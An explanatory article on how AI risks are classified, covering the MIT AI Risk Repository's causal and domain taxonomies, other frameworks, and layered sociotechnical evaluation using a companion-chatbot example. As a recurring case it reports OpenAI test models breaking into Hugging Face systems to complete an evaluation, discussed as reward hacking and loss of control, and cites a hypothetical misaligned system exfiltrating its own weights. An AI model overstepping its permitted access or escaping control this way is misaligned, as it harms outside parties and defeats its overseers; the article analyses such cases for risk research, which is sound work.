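# Taxonomies and layered models of AI risk, and the case for publishing them

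## What a risk taxonomy is and what it is for

A risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting risks by a stated rule. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use taxonomies to decide what to test before they release a model. Governments write them into law, and researchers use them to count what has gone wrong. The categories and vocabulary differ a good deal between documents. In ordinary speech, people often use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably, although safety engineers distinguish them.

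### Hazard, harm, risk and threat model

One example from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, is enough to separate the terms. In this invented exchange, someone tells a chatbot that they have a sudden headache, feel faint and sick, and see double, and asks whether their health is at risk. The chatbot answers that they are probably just hungover. According to a footnote, these are symptoms of an aneurysm, which needs emergency treatment.

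The hazard here is the model's tendency to produce false medical information. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as high voltage, whether or not it ever does. The harm is the damage, in this case the brain injury or death of a person who went back to bed. The risk is the possible harm weighted by its likelihood and severity. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced an industry safety benchmark of that name, takes much the same definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

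Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the better one. If so, the error rate alone doesn't measure the risk, and a developer could reduce the number of wrong answers and still raise the risk.

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with which means. For the hungover reply, the threat model is roughly that an ill person consults a chatbot instead of a doctor, the chatbot misjudges the symptoms, the person believes it, and nobody calls an ambulance. A different threat model can end in the same injury. For example, a swindler who sells a useless remedy might use the same chatbot to write reassuring advice for his customers. Anyone building a taxonomy has to decide whether those two cases belong in one category or two. If the developer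 adds a safeguard, such as a rule that directs anyone with these symptoms to emergency services, the risk that remains is called the residual risk.

### Lists, taxonomies and registers

A bare list of dangers is hard to use. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) examined several lists of computer attacks made by security experts, including one of 24 terms such as "dumpster diving", "viruses and worms" and "logic bombs". A virus may contain a logic bomb, so a reader cannot tell which term such an attack belongs under. A complete list would also be unmanageably long and would not show how different kinds of attack relate to each other. A similar list for AI might contain "bad medical advice", "false statements", "overreliance" and "chatbots", and the hungover reply fits all four.

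A taxonomy adds definitions and some structure, though writers differ on how much structure it needs. Hjørland, in the encyclopedia article *Classification*, finds that some insist on a hierarchy while others use "taxonomy" as a synonym for "classification". The engineering consortium MLCommons, in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), describes a taxonomy as a way of grouping items into broader categories, "often with a hierarchical structure".

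A risk register, unlike a taxonomy, is an organisation's record of the risks it has found in its own systems. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that a register should also include the scope and assumptions of the organisation's assessment, the methods it used, and a history of changes. A taxonomy might have a category for unsafe medical advice that any company could use, while one company's register might record that its own symptom checker misses strokes when users write in Spanish. Because the two are separate, a company can publish its categories and keep its register private.

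### What makes a good classification

Logicians worked out the rules long before anyone needed them for AI. Frické, in *Logical division*, gives the textbook version. Each division should rest on one basis, a single question that can also go by the name of axis. The resulting categories should not overlap, and together they should cover everything in the class. Howard and Longstaff add a practical test, which is that different people sorting the same item should put it in the same place. (They also want a taxonomy to be accepted and useful, which is harder to check in advance.)

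These rules are ideals. Howard and Longstaff expect even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short somewhere, because it only approximates reality, and Hjørland points out that the strict rules belong to certain theories of classification, not to classification as such. A taxonomy that breaks a rule can therefore still be useful, but each breach has drawbacks, and AI risk makes every rule hard to follow.

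A taxonomy should divide its subject on a single basis. Frické illustrates a breach of this rule with an example from a 1918 logic book, which divides men into Americans, Englishmen, Irishmen, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists. A French artist belongs in two classes because the division mixes nationality with trade. Weidinger and colleagues' six risk areas have the same flaw. Misinformation is a kind of bad output, malicious use is a matter of intent, and human-computer interaction is a setting. The hungover reply is misinformation, but the same words become malicious use when the swindler sends them, and an interaction harm if the patient believed them because the chatbot seemed human. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 government summit, has only three categories: malicious use, malfunctions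 and systemic risks. Even there, intent distinguishes the first category and breadth of effect the last. Mixed lists probably persist because they give different teams a convenient heading. A team that fights fraud looks for intent, and a team that designs chatbots looks for the setting.

Overlap is a problem even when the categories are clearly separated, because a real event usually involves several failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) sorted 547 reports of trouble with AI coding assistants from the software site GitHub. It aimed for mutually exclusive categories but had to allow several labels per report because many incidents involved more than one failure. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) deliberately lets similar specific harms appear under more than one of its nine harm types. That is a sensible choice, but readers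 of the resulting statistics have to remember that the category counts can add up to more than the number of incidents.

AI taxonomies fail the test of completeness more openly than any other. Weidinger and colleagues, who worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, left out risks from training models, risks from models that combine language with vision, and risks that depended on abilities they thought were several years away. They described the result as a snapshot. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope between the 2025 and 2026 editions, excluding bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Neither choice is a mistake, but readers forget such boundaries, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier researchers that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness. Adding an "other" category makes a taxonomy formally complete but doesn't specify which risks belong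 there.

Two readers may apply the same taxonomy differently. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled reports of how organisations had responded to AI incidents. Their agreement was 0.66 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both people applied by the number either applied. On one subcategory, protections against conflicts of interest, agreement fell to 0.17. The overall agreement counts as substantial by the usual conventions, and the figures do not transfer directly to risk taxonomies because the categories covered responses, not risks. Still, disagreement over a third of the labels is tolerable in research but much less so where a label brings a legal duty. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may exploit vague definitions to lighten their regulatory burden.

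### Three meanings of "layer"

Much of the confusion in this field comes from people using "layer", and its near-synonyms "level" and "tier", for three unrelated things.

In one sense of the term, a layered model sorts risks by where the harm arises, at successive levels such as the AI model, its users and society. The false answer about the headache arises in the AI model. The misplaced trust arises between the AI model and the patient. If the same thing happens to a great many patients, people may lose confidence in medical information generally, which is harm at the level of society. A developer who tests the AI model by itself will catch the false answer but can learn little about the other two problems.

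"Level" can also mean a rank of danger, for which "danger level" is a clearer term. OpenAI ranks a model's abilities in certain areas as High if they significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if they open a new route with no ready precedent. Microsoft has four ranks, from low to critical. These ranks measure how severe the harm could be, not whether it starts in the model or in society.

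Ziosi and colleagues group safeguards into layers of defence, according to whether they apply to the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider ecosystem. One safeguard may stop a harm that another missed. For example, the developer of a health chatbot could remove quack remedies from the training data, train the model to urge emergency care when needed, and filter its answers, and hospitals could warn patients not to rely on it.

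Weidinger and colleagues caution against assuming that a harm at one level calls for a safeguard at the same level, an easy mistake to make because the words "model" and "system" appear in lists of both harms and defences. Leaks of private data, for instance, originate in the training data. Developers can remove the private data there, but they can also restrict who may use the finished model and for what.

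### The jobs a taxonomy does

Inside a company, the most basic use of a risk taxonomy is to help people think of risks they would otherwise miss. Ziosi and colleagues cite a recommendation to use taxonomies to reduce such blind spots and give different teams a shared understanding of the risks.

The categories determine the tests. AILuminate covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to specialized advice, and its makers commissioned 1,000 test prompts per category for each of two sets, 24,000 in all. A hazard outside the 12 gets no prompts of its own. The wording of a category matters just as much. Medical advice falls under specialized advice, and Ghosh and colleagues tell graders to check whether a response contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but not to judge its accuracy. The reply about a hangover fails because it has no disclaimer, but it would pass if it also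 suggested consulting a doctor, even if the user had an aneurysm. Ghosh and colleagues say they designed the taxonomy for hazardous content in responses, not for assessing the risk of actual harm.

Risk categories can also help determine when safeguards apply. Many large developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a document stating which severe risks the company tracks, at what level it acts on them, and how. Most of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of model ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. Each threshold belongs to a category, so no threshold covers an ability that fits no category.

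Taxonomies are also used to label content, and their categories change as people reuse them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small safety filter whose developers merged AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven classes so that each would have enough training examples. They widened the advice category to include other harms that take the form of advice, and left out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard was still unstable. Two filters with categories derived from AILuminate can therefore differ on what counts as harmful advice.

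Categories also let people file incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents from the news, gives each incident one of four risk levels from the EU's AI Act, one or more subject tags, and one causal tag. The causal tag combines three questions: whether an AI or a human caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. Each question has two answers, so there are eight possible tags. The hungover reply would be tagged as AI, unintentional, after release. Because each question gets its own column, RiskNet avoids much of the confusion in the French artist example. A developer could keep its internal incident reports in the same form.

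Outside the company, legislators use categories to decide who owes what duties, as in the AI Act's risk levels. Researchers need them to compare different sources. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) applies the same categories to the risks that developers mention in their model documentation, the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository (a large collection from published work), and the harms in news reports, and identifies which risks are missing from each source. Shared categories also let outsiders compare companies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine.

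A single taxonomy is unlikely to serve all these purposes well, because people training a filter want a few categories with many examples in each, while safety researchers looking for overlooked risks want many narrow categories.

### A short history

Weidinger and colleagues' report of 2021 is the usual starting point for classifying the risks of language models, the systems behind chatbots. The team held workshops at DeepMind to imagine what could go wrong, then searched the literature for gaps, and ended with 21 risks in six areas. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) presented a shorter version at a conference, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, and wrote that nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive taxonomy of these risks. They wanted to guide research, inform public debate and help organisations make decisions. They also separated observed risks from ones they only anticipated.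 Bad medical advice was already in the observed group in 2021, because medical practitioners had asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it had said yes.

METR introduced the idea behind the developers' frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Weidinger and colleagues had tried to map every risk of present-day language models, but these companies mostly asked which abilities of future models could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. Their most common answers were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR does not list wrong medical advice among the threat models for any of the twelve.

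## Sorting risks by cause, by domain and by harm

A taxonomy can sort risks by cause, by domain or by harm, and each method groups them differently. Sorting by cause classifies risks by who or what brought the harm about, whether it was deliberate, and when it happened. This helps in choosing remedies, because criminals and software faults require different defences, but it also groups a forged video with an engineered virus if someone made both deliberately. Sorting by domain classifies risks by subject, such as privacy or weapons. This suits organisations, since privacy lawyers and biosecurity experts tend to work in different departments, but a single domain can include both accidents and attacks. Sorting by harm classifies risks by who was hurt and how, which is what a victim or a court wants to know. It is less useful for prevention, because it groups financial losses from fraud with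 those from faulty software.

One event from 2026 is hard to classify by cause, by domain or by harm. On 21 July OpenAI announced that models under internal testing had gone beyond their intended bounds and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that runs an online repository of AI technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model used only inside OpenAI. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

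### How the MIT team built its repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository aims to bring together the published classifications of AI risk. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain why with an example in *The AI risk repository*. One framework uses "privacy" to mean that a model might leak sensitive information from its training data, and another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance, so a reader who compares only the headings will think the two frameworks agree.

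In April 2024 the team searched a large database of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that proposed a classification of AI risks. The search, together with leads from experts and citations, produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and moved likely matches up the queue. They stopped after 7,945 records, when their stopping rules indicated that further screening was unlikely to find more relevant documents. They then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, recommendations from experts and the public had added another 31, for a total of 74.

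The team left out documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector or one category of risk. A classification of the dangers of medical AI would therefore be missing.

The team copied out every category and subcategory of risk from the 74 documents, keeping the original wording as far as possible, and ended up with 1,725 entries. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The initiative's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the current total as more than 1,700. Many frameworks repeat each other, so the number of distinct risks is smaller than the number of entries. For example, the collection includes three taxonomies led by Weidinger, and a risk that appears in all three is counted three times.

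To sort the entries, the team tried an existing taxonomy on a sample, changed whatever did not fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing. It did this twice because it found two kinds of framework that it could not merge, one about how risks come about and the other about what the dangers are.

To sort risks by cause, the team started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He combined two times (before and after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, and independently by the AI itself) to get eight pathways to a dangerous AI. The people sorting the risks found "cause" too broad because it also seemed to include intention and timing, so they replaced it with a narrower question about the actor.

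The domain taxonomy starts from the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, which has six areas. It adds categories for risks that did not fit well in those areas: failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and the effects of competition and weak governance.

### Who, whether on purpose, and when

The causal taxonomy asks the same three questions as RiskNet's causal tag, but allows "other" as an answer to each.

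- **Entity:** does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, or by an AI system?
- **Intent:** is the harm an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after deployment, which the team takes to mean the point at which end users, and not just developers, are using the product?

The coders classified each risk as its source presented it, and tried not to add their own view of the real cause. They placed 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%). The supplementary tables in Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, give the shares. By entity, 42% of the coded risks came from AI systems, 38% came from humans and 20% were coded as "other". By intent, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional. By timing, 62% came after deployment and 13% before it.

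With "other" set aside, the coded risks fall into the eight classes (2 × 2 × 2) as follows:

| Entity and intent | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 2% | 18% |
| Human, unintentional | 3% | 4% |
| AI, intentional | under 2% | 5% |
| AI, unintentional | 2% | 14% |

The two largest classes are people misusing a released system and a released system going wrong by accident. The eight classes together account for only about half of the coded risks, because the other half are coded "other" on at least one question. On the entity question, "other" includes both risks that arise from human–AI interaction and risks whose author never said who was responsible, so a careful account of shared responsibility can get the same label as a vague sentence.

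These percentages measure what people have written about, not how often things go wrong, so the 13% for risks before deployment is not evidence that development is safe. Slattery and colleagues worry that so much attention to released systems may lead people to overlook threats from development.

The Hugging Face incident is a case of this kind, and the three questions are harder to answer for it than they look. The models carried out the break-in, and Deutsche Welle described the model in its headline as going "rogue". The MIT coders would probably answer "AI", since they follow the account they are coding. But people at OpenAI chose the test and were responsible for containing it, and Axios reported that the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier. An investigator could reasonably answer "human", or choose "other" on the grounds that people and AI caused the harm together.

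Whether the incident counts as intentional depends on which entity is treated as its cause. OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face, so a human cause would be unintentional. According to OpenAI, the models broke in to complete the evaluation. That looks intentional under the MIT definition, which requires only an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and so applies whether or not a model can want anything.

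The incident may not fit neatly into either timing category, before or after deployment. It happened during a test, but Axios describes only one of the two models as internal-only. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, then a deployed model did some of the damage during a test.

If we put that complication aside, the most likely labels are AI, intentional and before deployment, a class with under 2% of the coded risks. The main alternative, human, unintentional and before deployment, has 3%. Either way, the incident falls in a nearly empty part of the table. One of the MIT team's examples of a risk before deployment is a coding error that leaves the model vulnerable, and a flaw like that usually causes harm after deployment. Few framework writers seem to have pictured a model harming an outside company while its developer was still testing it.

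### Seven domains

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The shares below are of the 1,506 entries that the team could place.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 13% |
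| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of a shared reality | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
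| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% |

Alongside subjects, this list includes a cause ("malicious actors"), a harm ("environmental harm") and a hazard ("dangerous capabilities"). The domains also overlap, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs under both misinformation and malicious actors. In such cases the coders picked the single most relevant category, which affects the totals. Misinformation has the smallest share of any domain partly because deliberate falsehood has a subdomain in another domain.

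The Hugging Face incident fits "AI pursuing its own goals" better than the subdomain with "cyberattacks" in its name, which covers people using AI systems to develop or use weapons, including digital ones. Although OpenAI had set the task, the definition of "AI pursuing its own goals" includes reward hacking, in which a model scores well by means its designers did not intend. The incident also fits "dangerous capabilities", which lists skill at hacking. A coder would have to choose one subdomain, and two sensible coders might choose differently.

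Classifying by harm gives yet another picture. One of the newer frameworks in the repository, by Li and colleagues, separates harm from cause. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, it sorts 499 publicly reported incidents by the type of harm, how the harm occurred and who experienced it. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face in Unprecedented Cyber Incident* (2026) does something similar for the July break-in. It is an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor and does not represent the organisation's official views. It lists the harms as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational" and the affected stakeholder as business. According to its summary, no customer data was stolen. A burglary at a data centre could get the same labels, which don't show that an AI system acted without instructions. The entry also classifies the event as a disruption of critical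 infrastructure, which is debatable for a repository of AI models.

### What happens when the axes cross

Cause and domain each leave something out, so it is natural to use both. Combining the eight causal classes with the 24 subdomains gives 192 cells. Counting "other" as an answer raises this to 27 causal classes and 648 cells. A finer grid lets a reader ask narrow questions, such as what has been written about AI systems that discriminate by accident after release, but it leaves fewer entries in each cell. Only about 700 entries have a definite answer to all three causal questions, an average of fewer than four for each of the 192 cells.

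At least 56 of the 192 cells have no entries, and the true number is probably a good deal higher. Slattery and colleagues do not print the full grid, but their supplementary tables are enough to work out this minimum. Counting only human or AI as the entity and only intentional or unintentional as the intent gives 4 × 24 = 96 combinations with the subdomains. Twenty of these have no entries, and each splits in two by timing, which makes 40 empty cells. Six subdomains have no entries before deployment, which accounts for 24 empty cells, 8 of them already counted.

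A cell can be empty for several reasons. All three subdomains under "malicious actors" have no entries for unintentional human acts because malicious acts are intentional by definition. AI welfare is empty almost everywhere because it makes up less than 1% of all entries. It is less clear why the fraud subdomain has no entry in which an AI system is the intentional cause, since an AI agent told to raise money could plausibly deceive people to do so. Perhaps no one listed that risk, or perhaps the coders put it under AI pursuing its own goals, and the grid alone doesn't show which. Someone looking for overlooked dangers should therefore check why a cell is empty before concluding that a risk was missed.

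Each added axis makes the problem worse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes a 2025 framework by Chin for catastrophic risks with seven attributes, including intent, competency, entity and reach. Even with only two values per attribute, that would make 2⁷ = 128 classes before subject area is added. Chin applies the scheme to only six risks, such as cyber offence and sudden loss of control, and with so few risks the attributes work better for describing each one than for sorting them into classes.

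### Other ways to make the first cut

Most readers see three to six headings at the top of a report rather than a grid, and the choice of headings matters more than one might expect.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks under three headings that mix intent with breadth of effect. Malicious use covers cyberattacks, criminal content, manipulation, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy. The Hugging Face incident was a cyberattack without a malicious user, so it belongs under loss of control. A security official who read only the section on cyberattacks could miss this kind of incident.

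A group convened by the World Internet Conference, an internet governance organisation, produced a more recent division. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) sorts risks by impact into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. Although impact is the stated basis, "misuse" is a cause and "catastrophic" is a degree of severity, which makes the July break-in hard to place. The group defines catastrophic and existential risks as having widespread consequences that are difficult to reverse, and says they mainly involve loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The break-in's cause fits that area, but it did far too little damage to belong there. Critical systems may fit the damage better,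 but that heading leaves out what was unusual about the event.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, ask what source a catastrophe would come from, and give four answers:

- Malicious use is the intentional source: someone sets out to do large-scale damage with AI.
- The AI race is the structural one. Competition pushes companies and countries to release unsafe systems, even though this is in nobody's interest.
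- Organisational risks are accidental. The paper's precedents are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle.
- Rogue AIs are the internal source, in which the AI itself escapes control.

Two of the four have a strong claim on the Hugging Face incident. Under rogue AIs the paper discusses proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a flawed objective to an extreme, and a model that breaks into another company's systems to complete a test looks like a clear example. But a serious accident at a developer, preceded by weeks of warning signs, is also what the paper means by organisational risk. For organisational failures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend audits, several layers of defence and better information security. For rogue AIs they mostly recommend research into control. (To blame the AI race, one would need evidence that competition had rushed the testing.)

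Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, divide risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting as one group, and whether they meant it. They borrow from fault tree analysis, a method by which safety engineers trace every way a system can fail. The analyst starts from a harm to society as a whole and works through yes-or-no questions in order:

1. Is one group primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. The 2010 "flash crash" is the example: trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.
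2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation, and if so it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Each question has only two answers, so every societal-scale harm falls into exactly one category, which is an advantage over the other schemes. Critch and Russell point out that a scheme can be exhaustive without being useful, as it would be if it sorted harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

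Strictly speaking, the tree does not apply to the Hugging Face incident, because the harm was not on the scale of a society. Suppose the damage had been much larger. OpenAI is plainly the accountable group, which rules out Type 1. The second question is "Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society?", and the answer depends on what "it" refers to. If "it" means the internal test, OpenAI presumably did not expect a major impact, so the incident is Type 2, and Critch and Russell's examples of Type 2 include a lab leak. If "it" means the models, OpenAI surely does expect a major impact, and a company that tests its models for hacking ability must also have anticipated some risk from them. That would make the incident Type 4, "wilful indifference", which is a very different accusation from a lab leak.

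*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups together risks that call for similar safeguards. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across most non-physical tasks, and divides the risks mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, nobody means harm, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to any one of them would have prevented the harm.

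The July incident does not count as misuse, because the user was the developer. Whether it counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on the word "knowingly". Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to cover biases that a model picked up in training and cases where the model does not try to hide what it is doing. They also limit mistakes to short sequences of outputs whose harmful results the system did not foresee. An extended break-in at another company is hard to describe that way, so misalignment is the better label, though someone with access to the models' records might conclude otherwise.

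The same paper describes its categories as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and says that many real cases are likely to be mixtures. In its example, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy its own trained parameters out of the company. For such cases, the paper advises using the safeguards from each area involved. The same advice works for the Hugging Face incident. A developer can treat its models as untrusted insiders, monitoring them and limiting their access, and can also order the audits that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, without first deciding whether the models or the organisation were more to blame. A researcher who has to count the incident under a single heading must make that decision.

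## Layered models of how harm arises

In a layered model, the same risk can appear at the level of the AI model, its users and society, so it doesn't need a single heading. The approach comes from safety engineering. In industries that handled hazardous materials in fixed processes, engineers examined how each part could fail and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that this isn't adequate where people and software interact freely. The combination can hurt someone even when every part works as designed.

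### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

The 2023 paper, from Google DeepMind, divides safety evaluation into three layers according to what evaluators examine.

| Layer | What evaluators examine | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its parts: outputs, training data, filters, energy use | Benchmarks, human annotation of outputs, adversarial testing |
| Human interaction | What happens to people who use the system or see its outputs | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use |
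| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy and the environment | Pilot studies and staged release, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations |

"Capability" here covers both what a model is able to do and what it tends to do, such as repeating stereotypes or getting facts wrong.

Each layer needs its own measure of the same risk. For dangerous biological information, Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing at the capability layer whether the model can produce it. At the interaction layer, evaluators could measure how hard it is for a person to use the information maliciously, or how likely someone is to make a dangerous compound by accident while using the model as a laboratory assistant. At the systemic layer, they could model how the resulting hazard might spread.

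The three layers have no set order or ranking, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. The boundaries between them are gradual, since a tester trying to break a model learns something about both the model and how hard it is to misuse. The layers also influence each other. For instance, the opinions of the people who label training data come from their society and end up in the model.

### A companion chatbot at each layer

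Suppose a company sells a chatbot companion to people who live alone, and some come to depend on it. One is a widower who used to play cards on Thursdays and now stays home to talk to the app.

At the capability layer, testers could check whether the model asks users to stay when they say goodnight, agrees with everything they say, or compares itself favourably with their friends. Testers would need long conversations, because a single warm reply is weak evidence.

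At the interaction layer, researchers could give the app to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and follow everyone for some months, asking how often they had tried to cut down and failed, and how often they saw friends. Weidinger and colleagues mention the hypothesis that isolation from overuse of technology may show up only after frequent exposure, and in the hours between sessions. If that is right, the company's conversation logs will contain little evidence of the harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes among its priorities real-world trials of mental-health effects, rolled out gradually as in clinical trials. It also recommends monitoring during use to identify users who may be vulnerable.

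At the systemic layer, the harm reaches people who never installed the app. The card players have lost their fourth player. If several of them also stay at home, an evening with the chatbot looks better to everyone who is left. To use invented numbers, if each hour a person withdraws from company leads others to withdraw for half an hour in total, one lost hour grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 hours. A trial that compared users with non-users in the same town would miss much of the additional hour, because the non-users are losing company too.

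Incident records would probably also miss the harm in a town where people gradually stop seeing each other, since there is no event to report. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates reported incidents for 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm, which it adds to the scheme it is based on. But it rates one incident at a time, and it acknowledges that it does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

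### Where evaluators were looking in 2023

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023 and that had been applied to a generative AI system. They sorted them by layer, area of harm and type of output. Most fell in the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact.

Three quarters of the evaluations in the collection also targeted text, while only four evaluations targeted audio and none targeted video. The team found 83 evaluations of representation harms, meaning the misrepresentation of social groups, but 60 of those covered only text and 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation. Harm to human autonomy, which would include dependence on a companion, was among the least covered areas.

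The survey relied on what one group of experts happened to know, and the researchers did not assume it was complete. They offer a plausible partial explanation for the clustering, which is that developers mainly published capability evaluations when announcing new models.

No comparable count by layer seems to have appeared since, so it's hard to say how far the balance has shifted. Later papers describe much the same gap without measuring it. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that reviews found most safety evaluations looked at single responses to prompts written by researchers. Those that involved people or several turns of conversation tended to assume a malicious user, unlike the widower. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that when people do take part, evaluators typically have them rate the model's outputs and do not study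 how the model affects them. Raters could read the widower's conversations and find every reply kind and harmless without learning about the card game.

### What it means for harm to "emerge"

Weidinger and colleagues write that some effects "may only emerge" when a system is used at large scale. "Emerge" can express several claims of different strengths, which need different evidence.

The weakest objection is that dependence is by definition a relation between a person and a product, so a model on a server cannot have it. This is true, but tests of the model can still indicate how strongly it encourages dependence, just as a chemist can measure the strength of whisky without studying the people who drink it.

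A somewhat stronger claim is that the harm was too small or too rare to notice among a few users. Suppose one user in 1,000 becomes seriously dependent. A study of 200 users has an 82% chance of including no such person (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), whereas ten million users would include about 10,000. Small average effects are also hard to detect. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of a twentieth of a standard deviation in how often people see friends. In both cases the total harm is the sum of what happens to individuals, and a large enough study of individuals would find it.

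The strongest claim is that adding up the effects on individuals misstates the overall harm, because people affect one another. The card club is one example. The 2023 paper takes another from earlier research, "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people rely on the same system and their work grows more alike. If they use it to write essays, each essay may be good, and someone who judges them one by one will miss the similarity.

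Anyone who makes the strongest claim needs to explain the mechanism, which for the companion app means showing that one person's withdrawal leads to another's. The claim doesn't imply that nobody could have predicted the harm, since the paper's own methods for the systemic layer include forecasts and simulations. Nor does it excuse the developer, since Weidinger and colleagues say that interactions between the layers, though complex, are often still within developers' control.

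Tests of the model alone could have shown that the companion would encourage dependence only if the problem appeared in its replies. If the model pleads with users who try to leave, a tester could discover this in an afternoon by saying goodnight fifty times, and the company could not reasonably call the harm a surprise. But if the replies are unremarkable and often suggest ringing a friend, people might still grow dependent because the app is available at three in the morning and will talk for as long as they like. Every transcript would then pass. A thoughtful tester might predict the dependence from the product's design, but only a study of users could establish how many became dependent and who they were.

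One practical check is to hold the model fixed and change its surroundings. If users' dependence falls when the company switches off late-night notifications, the model alone doesn't determine the harm. If dependence also falls when the company replaces the model but leaves the app unchanged, the model contributes. Both are probably true of most products.

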